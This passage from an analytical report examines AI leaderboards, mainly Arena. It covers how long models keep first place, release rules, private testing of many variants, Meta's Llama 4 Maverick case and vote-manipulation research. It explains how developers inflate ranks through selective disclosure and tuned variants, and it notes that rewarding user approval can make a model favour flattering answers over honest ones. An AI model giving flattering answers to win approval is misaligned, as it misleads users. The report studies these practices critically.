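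None of this money goes to the developers. An employee who knew a launch date could profit from it, but Kalshi's terms set an accountability level of $25,000 per contract for each trader, which is far less than a frontier model costs. The bets probably matter to companies mainly because they bring the ranking more publicity. In October 2026, for example, 商傳媒 reported that Polymarket's odds gave Google a 70% chance of finishing the month in first place. Meta's chance had risen only from about 1.5% to 3.5% after it launched Muse Wonder, so bettors did not expect a large company's model to take the lead just because it was new.

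### How long a lead lasts

The most widely repeated figure for how long a model stays in first place is an average of about 35 days. In January 2026 Peter Smith, writing for the website AIGazine, attributed it to an analysis by Arena of every leading model since mid-2023. On average, a model left the top five within five months and the top ten after about seven. OpenAI's o1, once a leader, had dropped to 56th.

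Tunguz's July 2026 post gives a similar average of 41 days, but he took that figure from his earlier post, *Darwin's Finches in AI*, whose examples date from around the beginning of 2025.

The betting results suggest that leads on Arena have since become longer. Three models, counting the versions of Claude Opus 4.6 as one, won all eleven month-end checks between them from August 2025 to June 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 won five in a row, or at least four months in first place if no other model led in between. It was still seventh in late November, nine months after its first win. Companies hold the lead longer than single models do, and first place passed from one company to another only twice in the 15 checks.

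Both sets of figures could be right, because a two-day lead and a four-month lead count equally in an average. Suppose four models lead for 5 days each and a fifth leads for 155. The average is 35 days, but the fifth model is in first place 89% of the time, so anyone who checks at the end of each month will nearly always see it there. A company about to take the lead therefore can't count on 35 days, since it may keep first place for only a few days or for several months.

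Models have recently held first place on the Artificial Analysis index for shorter periods. Claude Fable 5 was still first on 17 July, after 38 days, but four rival launches in eight days had cut its lead from four points to one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 replaced it soon afterwards. Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5 of the index for one day before Gemini 4 Carbon overtook it, and Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Carbon by late November.

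Artificial Analysis also changed the index itself four times in under three months, about as often as the lead changes hands by the 35-day estimate. It issued a small revision on 6 August, version 4.2 on 4 September, version 4.3 later that month and version 5 on 27 October. When it announced version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) said it had held back updates to keep the index stable through recent big launches. So the company considers developers' launches when it schedules scoring changes, and a developer can't know how long the current version will last.

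### Why a short lead can hurry a release

Suppose a company has a finished model that would enter a leaderboard in first place today. Suppose also that rivals will overtake a model of this quality after T days on average, with the same chance every day, whether or not the company has released it. If the company delays the release by d days, the chance that its model still enters in first place is e^(−d/T). On average, the delay loses the company T × (1 − e^(−d/T)) days in first place. The table compares T = 35 with T = 120, which is close to the length of Claude Opus 4.6's run in first place.

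| Delay | Chance of entering first, T = 35 | Chance of entering first, T = 120 | Days in first place lost, T = 35 | Days in first place lost, T = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 67% | 89% | 12 | 13 |
| 30 days | 42% | 78% | 20 | 27 |
| 60 days | 18% | 61% | 29 | 47 |

When leads are short, a company that delays a release by a month is more likely than not to miss debuting in first place. When leads last 120 days on average, the risk is about one in five. But a delayed model loses fewer days in first place when leads are short, because it would have had fewer anyway. Short leads therefore add to the pressure to release quickly only if much of the reward comes at launch. If the reward built up day by day, as it would if customers kept arriving for as long as the model led, short leads would make first place less valuable and slightly reduce the loss from a delay.

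Publicity is the reward with the best evidence behind it, and it comes mostly at launch. Google needed to be first only on the day it announced Gemini 4 Carbon, and the announcement still mentioned the model's rank after it lost the lead. Kalshi has similarly offered a bet that pays out if a company has the top model on any single day before a deadline.

The calculation leaves out any improvement the company makes while it waits. Another month of work might produce a model that stays in first place for longer, but it can't raise the debut rank of a model already certain to enter first. A company whose model would come second today doesn't risk losing a first-place debut by waiting, so wanting to be first can lead it to delay a release.

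## Why a listed rank usually requires a release

A company can take first place on Arena only with a model that the public can use. In spring 2025, LMArena told critics in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it had always published results only for publicly available models. LMArena explained elsewhere that people should be able to try a ranked model and check the result for themselves. Without the rule, a company could take first place with a model it never released. But a company that holds back a finished model for more safety testing gets no rank for it until release.

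### What Arena counts as public

A developer can qualify by publishing a model's weights, selling access through an API (a connection that lets other software use the model), or offering it in a public service such as the Gemini app. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, already included these three options in its policy of 31 May 2024.

Arena revised its rules after April 2025, when a critical research paper and complaints about Meta's Llama 4 entry drew scrutiny to its testing. The table compares the 2024 policy with LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* from mid-2025 and the 30 April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

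| Rule | May 2024 | Mid-2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to qualify | Open weights, API or public service | The same | The same, or early release on Arena |
| Required access | Two weeks on Arena after listing | Two weeks on Arena after listing | 30 days after launch |
| Private tests of several variants (versions) of a model | Not mentioned | Explicitly allowed | Explicitly allowed |
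| Scores based on votes from before launch | No special label | No special label | Marked preliminary |
| Public list of retired models | No | From 15 June 2025 | Yes |

The early-release option affects launch timing most. A company can offer an unreleased model in Arena's own chat and receive a public score if it publicly commits to a general release within two weeks of the score. It must also confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. If the company misses the deadline or releases a different model, Arena removes the entry until it can evaluate the public version.

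A company can get its rank up to two weeks before releasing a model, but it then has a deadline. If its staff find a serious flaw a week after the score appears, they can fix the model, which makes it a different model from the one that was scored, or postpone the release. Either way, the company could lose its listing. The loss is temporary, but most of the publicity comes at the start.

Arena's current policy accepts only models entered by their own developers and requires access to be global, so a model available only in one country or to approved customers doesn't qualify. The policy is undated, but it mentions the agent mode that Arena introduced in mid-2026.

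The 30-day rule stops a company from taking first place with a brief release and then withdrawing the model, but Arena doesn't seem to apply it mechanically. On 15 June 2026, Arena added Claude Fable 5 to its search table while Anthropic had the model suspended and the public couldn't use it. On 12 July, Arena recalculated the model's scores on four tables, including that one, using only votes collected since the model's return on 1 July. Arena may have removed the model for part of the time between those dates, but its changelog wouldn't show this because retirements are recorded in a separate list.

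A model retired from battles stops collecting votes. In 2024, LMSYS reserved the right to take a model off the leaderboard a month after the public lost access to it. Arena can now retire a model for other reasons, such as when there is a newer model in the same series, or when several developers offer cheaper models with better Arena scores. A company that releases nothing new can therefore have its old model retired from battles even if it keeps that model available.

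### From code name to public rank

Google's image model Gemini 2.5 Flash Image first appeared on Arena as "Nano-Banana", a code name that LMArena later explained to its users. Under the current rules, a code-named model stays in battles until it has enough votes for a stable score. Arena then privately shares the score and conversation data with the developer and removes the model from battles. The developer can withdraw the model before the test is finished without being publicly identified.

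If the developer releases the model, Arena lists it under its official name. Its first public score can come from votes cast before launch, and Arena marks that score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. In spring 2025, LMArena had planned to mark a score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes, but only if more than ten models had been tested in parallel before release. The label that Arena introduced on 18 September 2025 applies to every privately tested model, but Arena has no fixed number of votes for removing it.

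Private testing allows a model to have a rank on launch day. Arena listed GPT-5 on its text, web development and vision tables on 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released it, and the votes for three tables would be hard to collect in a few hours. Other models are ranked later. According to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, a copy of Arena's announcements, Claude Fable 5.2 joined the web development table on 9 November 2026 and the text table ten days later.

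A company has much less control after a release. Once Arena begins testing a public model, it doesn't pause or stop the test, and it publishes the score at the end. The 2024 policy let a developer ask for its score one day before the listing, but the current policy has no such provision. A company that fears an embarrassing rank has to improve the model before launch or not release it.

### How private votes can affect the launch date

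At least one model in every Arena battle is publicly available, so Arena never compares two code-named models with each other. A developer testing a code-named model learns how it compares with models its rivals already offer, but learns nothing directly about what they will launch next.

Suppose 1,000 private votes give a new model a score of 1,535, which is 8 points more than Gemini 4 Carbon, the leader on the text table in late November 2026. The new model's margin of error would be about 22 points, and Carbon's was 10. If the two errors are independent and the company has no other evidence, there is about a 74% chance that the new model is really better. If 4,000 votes gave the same score, the chance would be about 85%.

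The company can be more confident of its debut rank than of its model's quality, because the private votes count towards the first public score. If it launches straight away, the model will probably enter at around 1,535 and take first place, even if the score was lucky. New votes may correct the score later, but by then the company will have announced that its model is the best. Waiting would give rivals time to launch something better.

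Private testing can bring a launch forward or delay it. A company that gets a disappointing private result, such as fourth place, can keep improving its model before release to avoid a public fourth place. Without leaderboards, companies would still compare their models with competitors' using their own tests and paid reviewers. Arena adds a forecast of the public rank, and that forecast has commercial value only because other people watch the ranking.

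### Getting attention without a general release

A company can get around the link between rank and release by promoting a model that the public can't use, or by releasing one that it describes as unfinished.

Previews are common on Arena, which lists them like other models if they meet its access rules. Baidu had three dated previews of Ernie 5.0 on the text table between 7 November and 22 December 2025, before a version without the preview label arrived on 14 January 2026. Arena added a preview of Tencent's Hy4 to its coding table on 27 August 2026, and the model itself was on another table by 19 November. A preview lets a company compete for a rank without claiming the model is finished. But a preview still counts as a release when the concern is undiscovered flaws, because the public is using the model.

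Code names can attract attention too. On 2 September 2025, a week after Arena listed Nano Banana under its official name, the site began filtering image requests out of its vision data because the model had brought in so much traffic. The podcast Latent Space, in *LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, credited the model with changing Google's market share "overnight". It's hard to separate the effect of the anonymous test from that of the launch, when people could use the model freely. Competitors can also visit Arena, where a strong model with an unfamiliar name is a sign that a launch may be close.

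Restricted access keeps a model from most users but lets some outsiders judge it. Anthropic has done this with Claude Mythos, which is open only to approved organisations. Arena's changelog up to late October 2026 has entries for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 but none for Mythos, and a model with restricted access wouldn't qualify for a listed rank under the current policy. Anthropic can still get publicity from Mythos, and customers with access can confirm or dispute the company's claims about it.

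OpenAI drew attention in 2026 with mathematical results from a model it hadn't released. This works well in mathematics because others can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it. A self-reported benchmark score is harder to trust when the model is internal, since nobody outside the company can repeat the test.

These routes should relieve some of the pressure on the company that uses them. If it can show that it is ahead by publishing proofs, it has less need to do so by selling the model. But they could increase the pressure on its competitors, who learn from the announcement that they are behind, perhaps months before they would have learned it from a release, and may bring their own work forward. A competitor with an equally strong internal model can publish results of its own, but one without such a model may release whatever it has, especially if that would put it first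 on a public leaderboard that doesn't list the stronger model.

Publicity without a release therefore probably reduces the pressure to release the strongest models, but it may increase the pressure on companies that are trying to catch up. Much of that added pressure would exist without leaderboards, because competitors can see from an impressive proof that they are behind, whether or not anyone ranks the models. Arena's early-release option, by contrast, moves the publicity forward but ties it to a release within two weeks, so it can't replace a release for long.

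### Who pays Arena

Arena decides what counts as a release, and the companies bound by its rules are also its customers. In 2024, when Arena was still an academic project, LMSYS said the site ran entirely on money, cloud credits and API credits donated without conditions.

Investors have since put about $450 million into Arena. It raised $100 million in May 2025 and $150 million in January 2026, when Reuters reported a valuation of $1.7 billion. It raised $200 million more in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). The investors named in reports of these rounds are mostly venture capital firms. They do not include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta, which Zhang lists as customers, although TechCrunch (2026) called the ranked companies Arena's "backers".

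Arena began selling evaluations in September 2025. By June 2026 its annualised revenue had reached $100 million, up from $30 million in December, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). The research firm Sacra thinks a small number of large customers, mainly leading AI developers and big companies, probably supplied most of the early revenue. Customers pay for what they use, and Sacra notes that revenue rises with the number of evaluations and votes they order, so Arena earns more when developers test more models.

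Zhang sees a conflict of interest in Arena selling services to the companies it ranks, because the need for revenue could push it to favour its largest customers. In *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, Sacra adds that even appearing to play favourites would hurt Arena, because its business depends on people believing that nobody can buy a place on the leaderboard.

Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, answered this objection on Latent Space by describing the public leaderboard as a charity. Developers can't pay to put a model on it or take one off, and the votes decide the score. Arena's refusal to stop a test after a model's release supports him, since it keeps customers from paying to hide a bad result. The rankings don't show obvious favouritism either. OpenAI is on Zhang's list of customers but had no model in the top fifteen of the text table in late November 2026.

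This answers the charge that Arena sells ranks, but a customer can benefit from Arena's rules without buying a rank. Developers that test more versions before launch have more to choose from and get more conversation data to improve their models. Arena could apply the same rules to everyone and still help the companies that can afford the most testing. It would also have a financial reason not to limit that testing.

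Outsiders could check the rankings for bias if they had all the votes. In its mid-2025 policy, LMArena promised to publish every vote used for the public leaderboard from 1 July 2025, so that anyone could reproduce the rankings. By April 2026, it promised only "a fraction of the data". Arena still publishes the code that calculates the scores, so outsiders can check the method, but they would need the remaining votes to check the rankings.

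## Testing many versions and publishing the best

A company that privately tests ten variants of a model and releases the one with the highest Arena score will usually enter the leaderboard higher than a company that tests only one, even if all ten variants are equally good. Votes are noisy, so equally good variants get different scores, and the highest score is probably too high. The same winner's curse inflates records on fixed tests, but here a company can increase the inflation by submitting more variants. Researchers call it selective disclosure when a developer publishes only its good results.

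### How much the best score exaggerates

If a company tests several equally good variants whose scores have independent, normally distributed errors, the expected error in the highest score depends only on the number of variants and the standard deviation of a single score. A model with 1,000 votes has a margin of error of about 22 Arena points, so the standard deviation of its score is about 11. With 4,000 votes, it is about 5.5.

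| Equally good variants | Expected error in the highest score, in standard deviations | In Arena points, 1,000 votes each | In Arena points, 4,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 11 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 12 |

On the text leaderboard from late November 2026, 17 points gained by luck would have moved a model whose true score matched tenth place up to third. Most of the gain from testing multiple variants comes from the first few, and going from 10 variants to 27 adds only 5 points.

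In practice some variants are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is real. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of τ and the votes add noise with a standard deviation of σ, the real share of the winner's lead over the average variant is τ²/(τ² + σ²) on average. For example, if ten variants have true scores with a standard deviation of 11 points and each receives 1,000 votes, the winner's expected lead is about 24 points, of which 12 are real and 12 are luck. With 4,000 votes each, the expected lead falls to about 19 points, of which 15 are real.

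The inflation in a score due to luck shrinks after launch as new votes come in. The private votes count towards the first public score, so if a variant had 1,000 private votes and then collects n new ones, the inflation shrinks to 1,000/(1,000 + n) of its original size. An inflation of 22 points falls to 7 after 2,000 new votes and to about 2 after 9,000. On a busy table, most of the inflation can disappear within days. Gemini 4 Carbon had 4,262 votes about a week after it entered the text table, but GPT-6 Astra took more than two months to reach 9,391 on the web development table.

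### A dispute over Arena's private tests

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited Arena for the period from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of them worked at Cohere, an AI developer with models on the leaderboard, and they had noticed that one of those models appeared in surprisingly few battles. They analysed 243 models from 42 developers and about 2 million battles, most of them from data that Arena had published. To find unreleased models, they also collected 5,800 battles from the live site in early 2025, recording the models' answers about their own identity.

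"The Leaderboard Illusion" attributed 27 private variants to Meta in March 2025, just before the company released Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on Arena's vision leaderboard, for a total of 43. Google had ten between January and March, and academic laboratories had none. These counts may not be exact because they rely on models' answers about who made them, which are sometimes wrong, but LMArena didn't dispute the 27 in its reply.

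LMArena disputed the claim that this was an unstated policy for a few favoured companies, replying that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for. LMSYS (2024) did cover private tests in the rules it published that month, and promised to release some of the votes with the model labelled "anonymous". The practice was therefore less secret than Singh and colleagues suggest, but the 2024 rules did not mention testing several variants at once, and a small developer could easily have read them without realising it could enter 27 variants.

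LMArena also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues count four Cohere variants on the main leaderboard, all of which they submitted for their own experiments. LMArena's figure makes it less likely that the site favoured large companies in general, but the figure doesn't explain why Meta had so many more tests than anyone else. Meta may have asked for more.

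#### Two copies of the same model

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling LMArena that they were the same. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena objected that the two margins of error overlap, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is true, since two equally good models with margins of about 21 points would differ by 12 points on average. But the experiment was meant to show what a company can gain from that noise by seeing both results and publishing the higher one.

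LMArena's objection had more force in spring 2025, when tied models still shared a rank, than it would have now.

Singh and colleagues also entered two different variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. Both had done well in Cohere's internal tests, but they scored 1,097 and 1,059 on Arena, with nine other models scoring between them. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so voters probably preferred the higher-scoring variant. In this case, a company would get useful information from the test as well as a flattering score.

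#### The 100-point claim

The size of the advantage is the most contested number. Singh and colleagues say in their summary that testing ten variants raises the best score by about 100 points, but they give about 50 points for 20 variants when describing the simulation. LMArena replied that the original figure came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores and had nothing to do with real results on Arena. It put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The method used for the table above gives 14 points for the same number of tests and votes, so LMArena's estimate is plausible.

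A gain of 50 points from testing 20 variants would require their scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points. Random variation in votes produces a standard deviation of only about 11 points at 1,000 votes per variant, so most of the spread would have to come from real differences between the variants. Only about 8 of the 50 points would then be luck, according to the formula for the winner's lead. LMArena is right on this point. Neither 50 nor 100 points is a good estimate of how much private testing inflates a score.

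LMArena overstated its case in saying that any non-trivial boost has to come from substantial improvements to the model. If a company tested 27 equally good variants with 1,000 votes each, the top scorer would gain about 22 points by luck alone. LMArena is right that new votes remove this bias for readers who check the table a few weeks later, but people who read the launch announcement still see the inflated score.

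#### Who gets the votes

Developers can learn from the prompts that visitors send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In early 2025, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for any model from the startup Reka. Private variants add to a company's share. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

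LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models because it left out open-weight models such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. By LMArena's own count, open models of all kinds had 40.9%. The two sides' figures are close when they cover the same models, since Singh and colleagues' shares for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%. LMArena also confirmed that it showed the best models more often, and said it did this to give visitors a better experience. So large companies did get much more data, but the two sides still dispute whether LMArena had a good reason.

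To estimate how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model, taking 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples from Arena battles. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts with an AI judge, the versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, did not improve. LMArena pointed out that no human voted in this experiment, so the 112% relative gain from the first version to the third isn't a gain on Arena itself. That's fair, but the results do suggest that training on Arena data helps with prompts like Arena's. Also, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again unchanged in January 2025.

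Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Arena's visitors ask different questions over time, so a model that no longer takes part keeps a score based on an older mix of prompts. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, removing one model halfway through changed how the others ranked.

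Arena now lists retired models and labels scores from private votes as preliminary, but it has not adopted the two proposals that would limit selective disclosure most directly. These were to publish the score of every private variant and to let each developer test only a few at once, for example three. With three equally good variants and 1,000 votes each, the expected inflation would be 9 points, compared with 22 for 27 variants. LMArena's team sees a benefit in letting developers choose among variants, and in The Decoder's report on the dispute it calls it "a positive thing" if private testing helps developers adapt models to millions of people's preferences. That benefit depends on how well votes reflect what people need from a model, and it doesn't justify inflated scores, which Arena could avoid by counting only votes cast after launch.

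### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. In the launch post, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Meta advertised "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". The score put Maverick in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Maverick was an open-weight model, so the result suggested that anyone could download one of the best models in the world.

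The second-place model differed from the one people could download. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), Meta acknowledged in the small print that it had given Arena a version "optimized for conversationality". Two days after the launch, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised, though The Verge notes that Meta had not explicitly broken the site's rules. In the same statement, which Willison (2025) also reproduced, LMArena promised to add the public version to the leaderboard and change its policy.

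LMArena released more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. When LMArena corrected for length and formatting, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. By 12 April the public version was listed separately, in 32nd place.

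Correcting for style explains only a small part of the fall from second place to 32nd, and luck in choosing among 27 variants probably doesn't explain much of the rest. The two ranks belonged to different models, and Meta had tuned the higher-ranked one for conversation. The case therefore goes further than ordinary selective disclosure, in which a company at least releases the variant that did well.

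Meta first responded that it experiments "with all types of custom variants". Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led its generative AI work, denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained the models on test questions. He said the uneven quality users reported came from services that had not yet set the models up properly.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (quoted in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*). LeCun has said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he may have been repeating what colleagues told him. But Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, reports that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions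 to raise its scores.

According to LeCun, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI unit. That unit's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, a year after Llama 4. The benchmark affair was only one reason for the upheaval, as the public model had also disappointed users in other ways. On one test of questions about long stories, Maverick got 28.1% right, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

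In an interview that Willison (2025) quoted on 1 May, Zuckerberg also played down the leaderboard, saying that benchmarks such as Arena often reflect uses that ordinary people don't have and that Meta tried to follow what users of its own products valued. He had an obvious reason to say so a few weeks after the affair, and Meta had itself cited the Arena score in its launch announcement.

### Extra copies of a public model

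A company can gain by making many entries even if it hides none of them. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, study a leaderboard on which every entry is public and a company may enter several copies of the same model. They assume that the Bradley-Terry model describes voters perfectly, so the only source of error in the rankings is the limited number of votes.

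Each copy collects its own votes and gets its own score. The company cares about its highest-ranked entry, so a second copy gives it another chance at a high score. If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of first place. If one of them enters five copies instead, there are 14 entries and its chance rises to 5/14, or 36%.

A copy also affects other models' scores, because every model now has a new opponent. This can help or hurt the company that added the copy, but Hays and colleagues prove that the effect becomes small when there are many models and many votes for each pair. They conclude that, under those conditions, another copy raises a company's expected reward if the model has a real chance of coming first in some ranking the company cares about, such as the ranking of open-weight models, and the company also has a real chance of losing that ranking.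 Another copy doesn't help if the model can't win or the company is certain to win anyway.

To measure the effect of testing many versions and publishing the best, researchers simulated new votes, treating Arena's scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true abilities. They added between one and five copies of each model in turn and recorded the best rank among them. With one extra copy, some models rose seven places or more. The gains were largest on the coding, expert and multi-turn leaderboards, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, and much smaller on the overall text leaderboard.

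Gains also mostly disappeared for the best models, partly because a model in third place can rise only two places and partly because the scores at the top are further apart. The simulation is therefore weaker evidence about competition for first place overall than about competition in the middle of the leaderboard or for first place in a smaller category.

On the text leaderboard from late November 2026, Google held the top three places and Anthropic held six of the next seven. These were different models, and both companies had other reasons to offer several, but each entry gave its company another chance at a lucky score. A company has to release a model to get that chance on a public leaderboard, so a noisy ranking rewards frequent releases.

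#### Asking companies to rank their own models

Hays and colleagues propose a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank, under which each company submits a ranking of its own models:

1. The leaderboard calculates scores from the votes as usual.
2. For each model, it looks at that model's score and the scores of all the models that the same company ranked above it.
3. The model's final score is the lowest of these.

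Say a company enters two copies of a model, X and Y, and ranks X first. If X scores 1,500 and Y scores 1,512, the rule lowers Y to 1,500. If X scores 1,512 and Y scores 1,500, nothing changes. Either way, the company's best final score is the one X received, and it had to rank X first before seeing the votes, so entering Y doesn't help. The leaderboard's operators don't need to know which entries are copies, which would be hard to establish when developers keep their models' weights secret.

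In the simulations, the rule removed nearly all the gains from copying, though a few models could still rise by about two places. The final rankings were also closer to the true order, even when companies made moderate mistakes about their own models, but not when those mistakes were very large.

A company might still submit a false ranking that places an open-weight model higher than it deserves. If the company's best model is closed and its second-best is open-weight, an unlucky score for the first would drag down the second and could cost the company first place among open-weight models. Hays and colleagues suggest applying the rule separately within each category, which removes this motive but can leave two models in a different order on different tables. Another version applies the rule only to models with overlapping score intervals, so that a false ranking can't override clear evidence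 from votes.

Copies entered one after another are a harder problem. A company could enter one copy, wait for its score, enter another and rank it above the first, and continue until one got a high score by luck. The simple version of the rule doesn't prevent this, and Hays and colleagues leave strategies that involve release timing to future work.

### Manipulating the votes

Private testing and extra copies can raise a model's rank without anyone voting dishonestly. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) examines more deliberate manipulation, using about 100,000 published Arena votes on 55 models. Adding ten copies of an unrelated model that the favoured model beats more often than its rivals do raised some models by up to 15 places. Dishonest votes, including votes in battles between other models, raised some by up to 20 places, and honest votes on prompts in a language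 that suited the favoured model raised some by up to 15. The largest rise, 45 places, came from combining well-chosen copies with well-chosen prompts. For ethical reasons, Fleisig and colleagues did not try any of this on the live site. They found that moving a model two or three places took less than 2% of the votes, and that the number needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the table. On Arena's text table, 2% would be about 185,000 votes. Cheating on that scale would be hard to hide, but smaller tables are more exposed.

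### What private testing does to a launch date

Testing 27 variants privately need not take much longer than testing one, because Arena can run them in parallel. How the company uses the results has a larger effect on when it releases a model. Suppose it will launch if at least one variant scores above the current leader, and otherwise keep working. Suppose also that each variant is really 10 points worse than the leader. The table gives the chance that at least one will still score above the leader, treating the leader's score as exact.

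| Variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 4,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 3% |
| 10 | 86% | 30% |
| 27 | Over 99% | 61% |

A company that tests one variant will usually learn that it isn't ahead and wait, but if it tests 27 with few votes each, it will almost always find one that seems good enough to launch. Testing many variants can therefore remove a reason for delay that a leaderboard would otherwise create. Extra variants help much less when the company is far behind. If the variants are really 30 points worse than the leader, testing 27 of them with 1,000 votes each gives only about an 8% chance that one will appear to win.

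A company with several tested variants can also respond quickly to a rival. On 14 November 2024 an experimental version of Google's Gemini took first place on Arena, and on 20 November a new version of OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced it. Google retook first place the next day with another experimental Gemini. Singh and colleagues argue that a company is unlikely to take the lead twice in a week unless it has been testing several variants at once. They have no internal records from Google, and the second model might have been due that day anyway. But if Google was responding to OpenAI, it must have had the model ready, because it can't have developed a new one in a day.

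Llama 4 fits either account of private testing. Meta had repeatedly postponed the launch because the model fell short of internal expectations, according to a report by The Information cited in The Verge. *Llama 4's Rocky Debut* describes the delay as slight. Meta tested its many variants in the last weeks before the launch, so it could have been using the extra time to improve the model or to look for a result good enough to announce. When asked why the launch was on a Saturday, Zuckerberg replied, "That's when it was ready." Whatever the reason, the experimental version's second place gave Meta a success to announce, even though the public model ranked 32nd. Without the experimental version, Meta would have had to launch without a good Arena score or wait for a better model.

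An unexpectedly good internal result could tempt a company to launch early even without leaderboards. A leaderboard makes a lucky result more valuable because the company can publish it as a rank. Choosing the final variant by leaderboard votes may also leave less time for safety testing. If the votes arrive a week before launch, the company has only a week to test the chosen variant, unless it has already tested every variant as carefully as it would test the final one.

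## Quick updates tuned to win votes

A company can also gain votes by training an existing model further on records of which answers users preferred. This takes far less time than building a new model, so a company that has just lost first place may be able to respond within weeks. Because votes depend on length, layout and tone as well as correctness, the extra training can raise a model's Arena score without making it better at difficult work.

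### From user preferences to a new version

Developers first pre-train a chatbot model on a huge amount of text, which can take months. Post-training then shapes how the model answers people, and a company can redo this stage without repeating pre-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its May 2024 launch in ChatGPT. The updates focused on personality and helpfulness, and each involved new post-training.

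An update based on user preferences typically goes through these steps:

1. The company records what users like. They may click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or choose between two answers shown side by side.
2. It turns the records into a reward signal, a number that estimates how much users will like an answer.
3. The model writes answers to many prompts, and training makes answers with a high reward more likely.
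4. The company tries the new version on a small share of its users. It can also enter the version on Arena under a code name.
5. If users prefer the new version, the company releases it.

For side-by-side choices, the second step commonly uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Arena's ranking also uses. The company fits a reward r to each answer so that 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))) matches how often users choose the first answer over the second. Training a model to earn this reward is close to training it for a higher Arena score, as long as the company's users and Arena's visitors have similar tastes.

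A small improvement can move a model up many places. A version that wins 55% of its battles against its predecessor gains about 35 Arena points under the rating formula. In late November 2026, 35 more points would have moved Kimi K3 from 22nd to second on the text leaderboard.

User approval is normally one of several reward signals, and its effect depends on its weight. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 for quality and 0.2 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.84 to 0.74. If approval makes up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.78 to 0.68.

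xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) describes an update of this kind. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took the training system it had built for Grok 4 and used it to improve style, personality, helpfulness and alignment, with AI models judging the answers. From 1 to 14 November 2025 it quietly gave early versions to a growing share of its users, and in blind comparisons they preferred Grok 4.1 to the previous model 64.78% of the time. On 17 November xAI announced that Grok 4.1 was first on Arena with 1,483 points, 31 ahead of any other company's model. Grok 4 had been 33rd.

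The announcement also reports fewer factual errors, so the update improved more than the model's style, but the announcement gives no results for mathematics or coding. AI judges speed up this work because the company doesn't have to wait for human votes. However, *Style Outweighs Substance*, a study of such judges, found that their preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. According to VentureBeat, Grok 4.1 held first place for only a few hours before Google released Gemini 3, which scored 1,501.

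### OpenAI and Google in 2024

A year earlier, OpenAI and Google had traded first place through quick updates. In August 2024, Google led Arena with an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Pro and mentioned this at its Made by Google keynote. A day later, a new version of GPT-4o took first place, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI knocks Gemini off the top of chatbot leaderboard*. It had 1,314 points, 17 more than Gemini, so it would be expected to win 52.4% of the votes between them.

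The table adds the November exchange that Singh and colleagues cite as a sign of private testing. The August dates come from the models' names, and the November dates are when each model took the lead.

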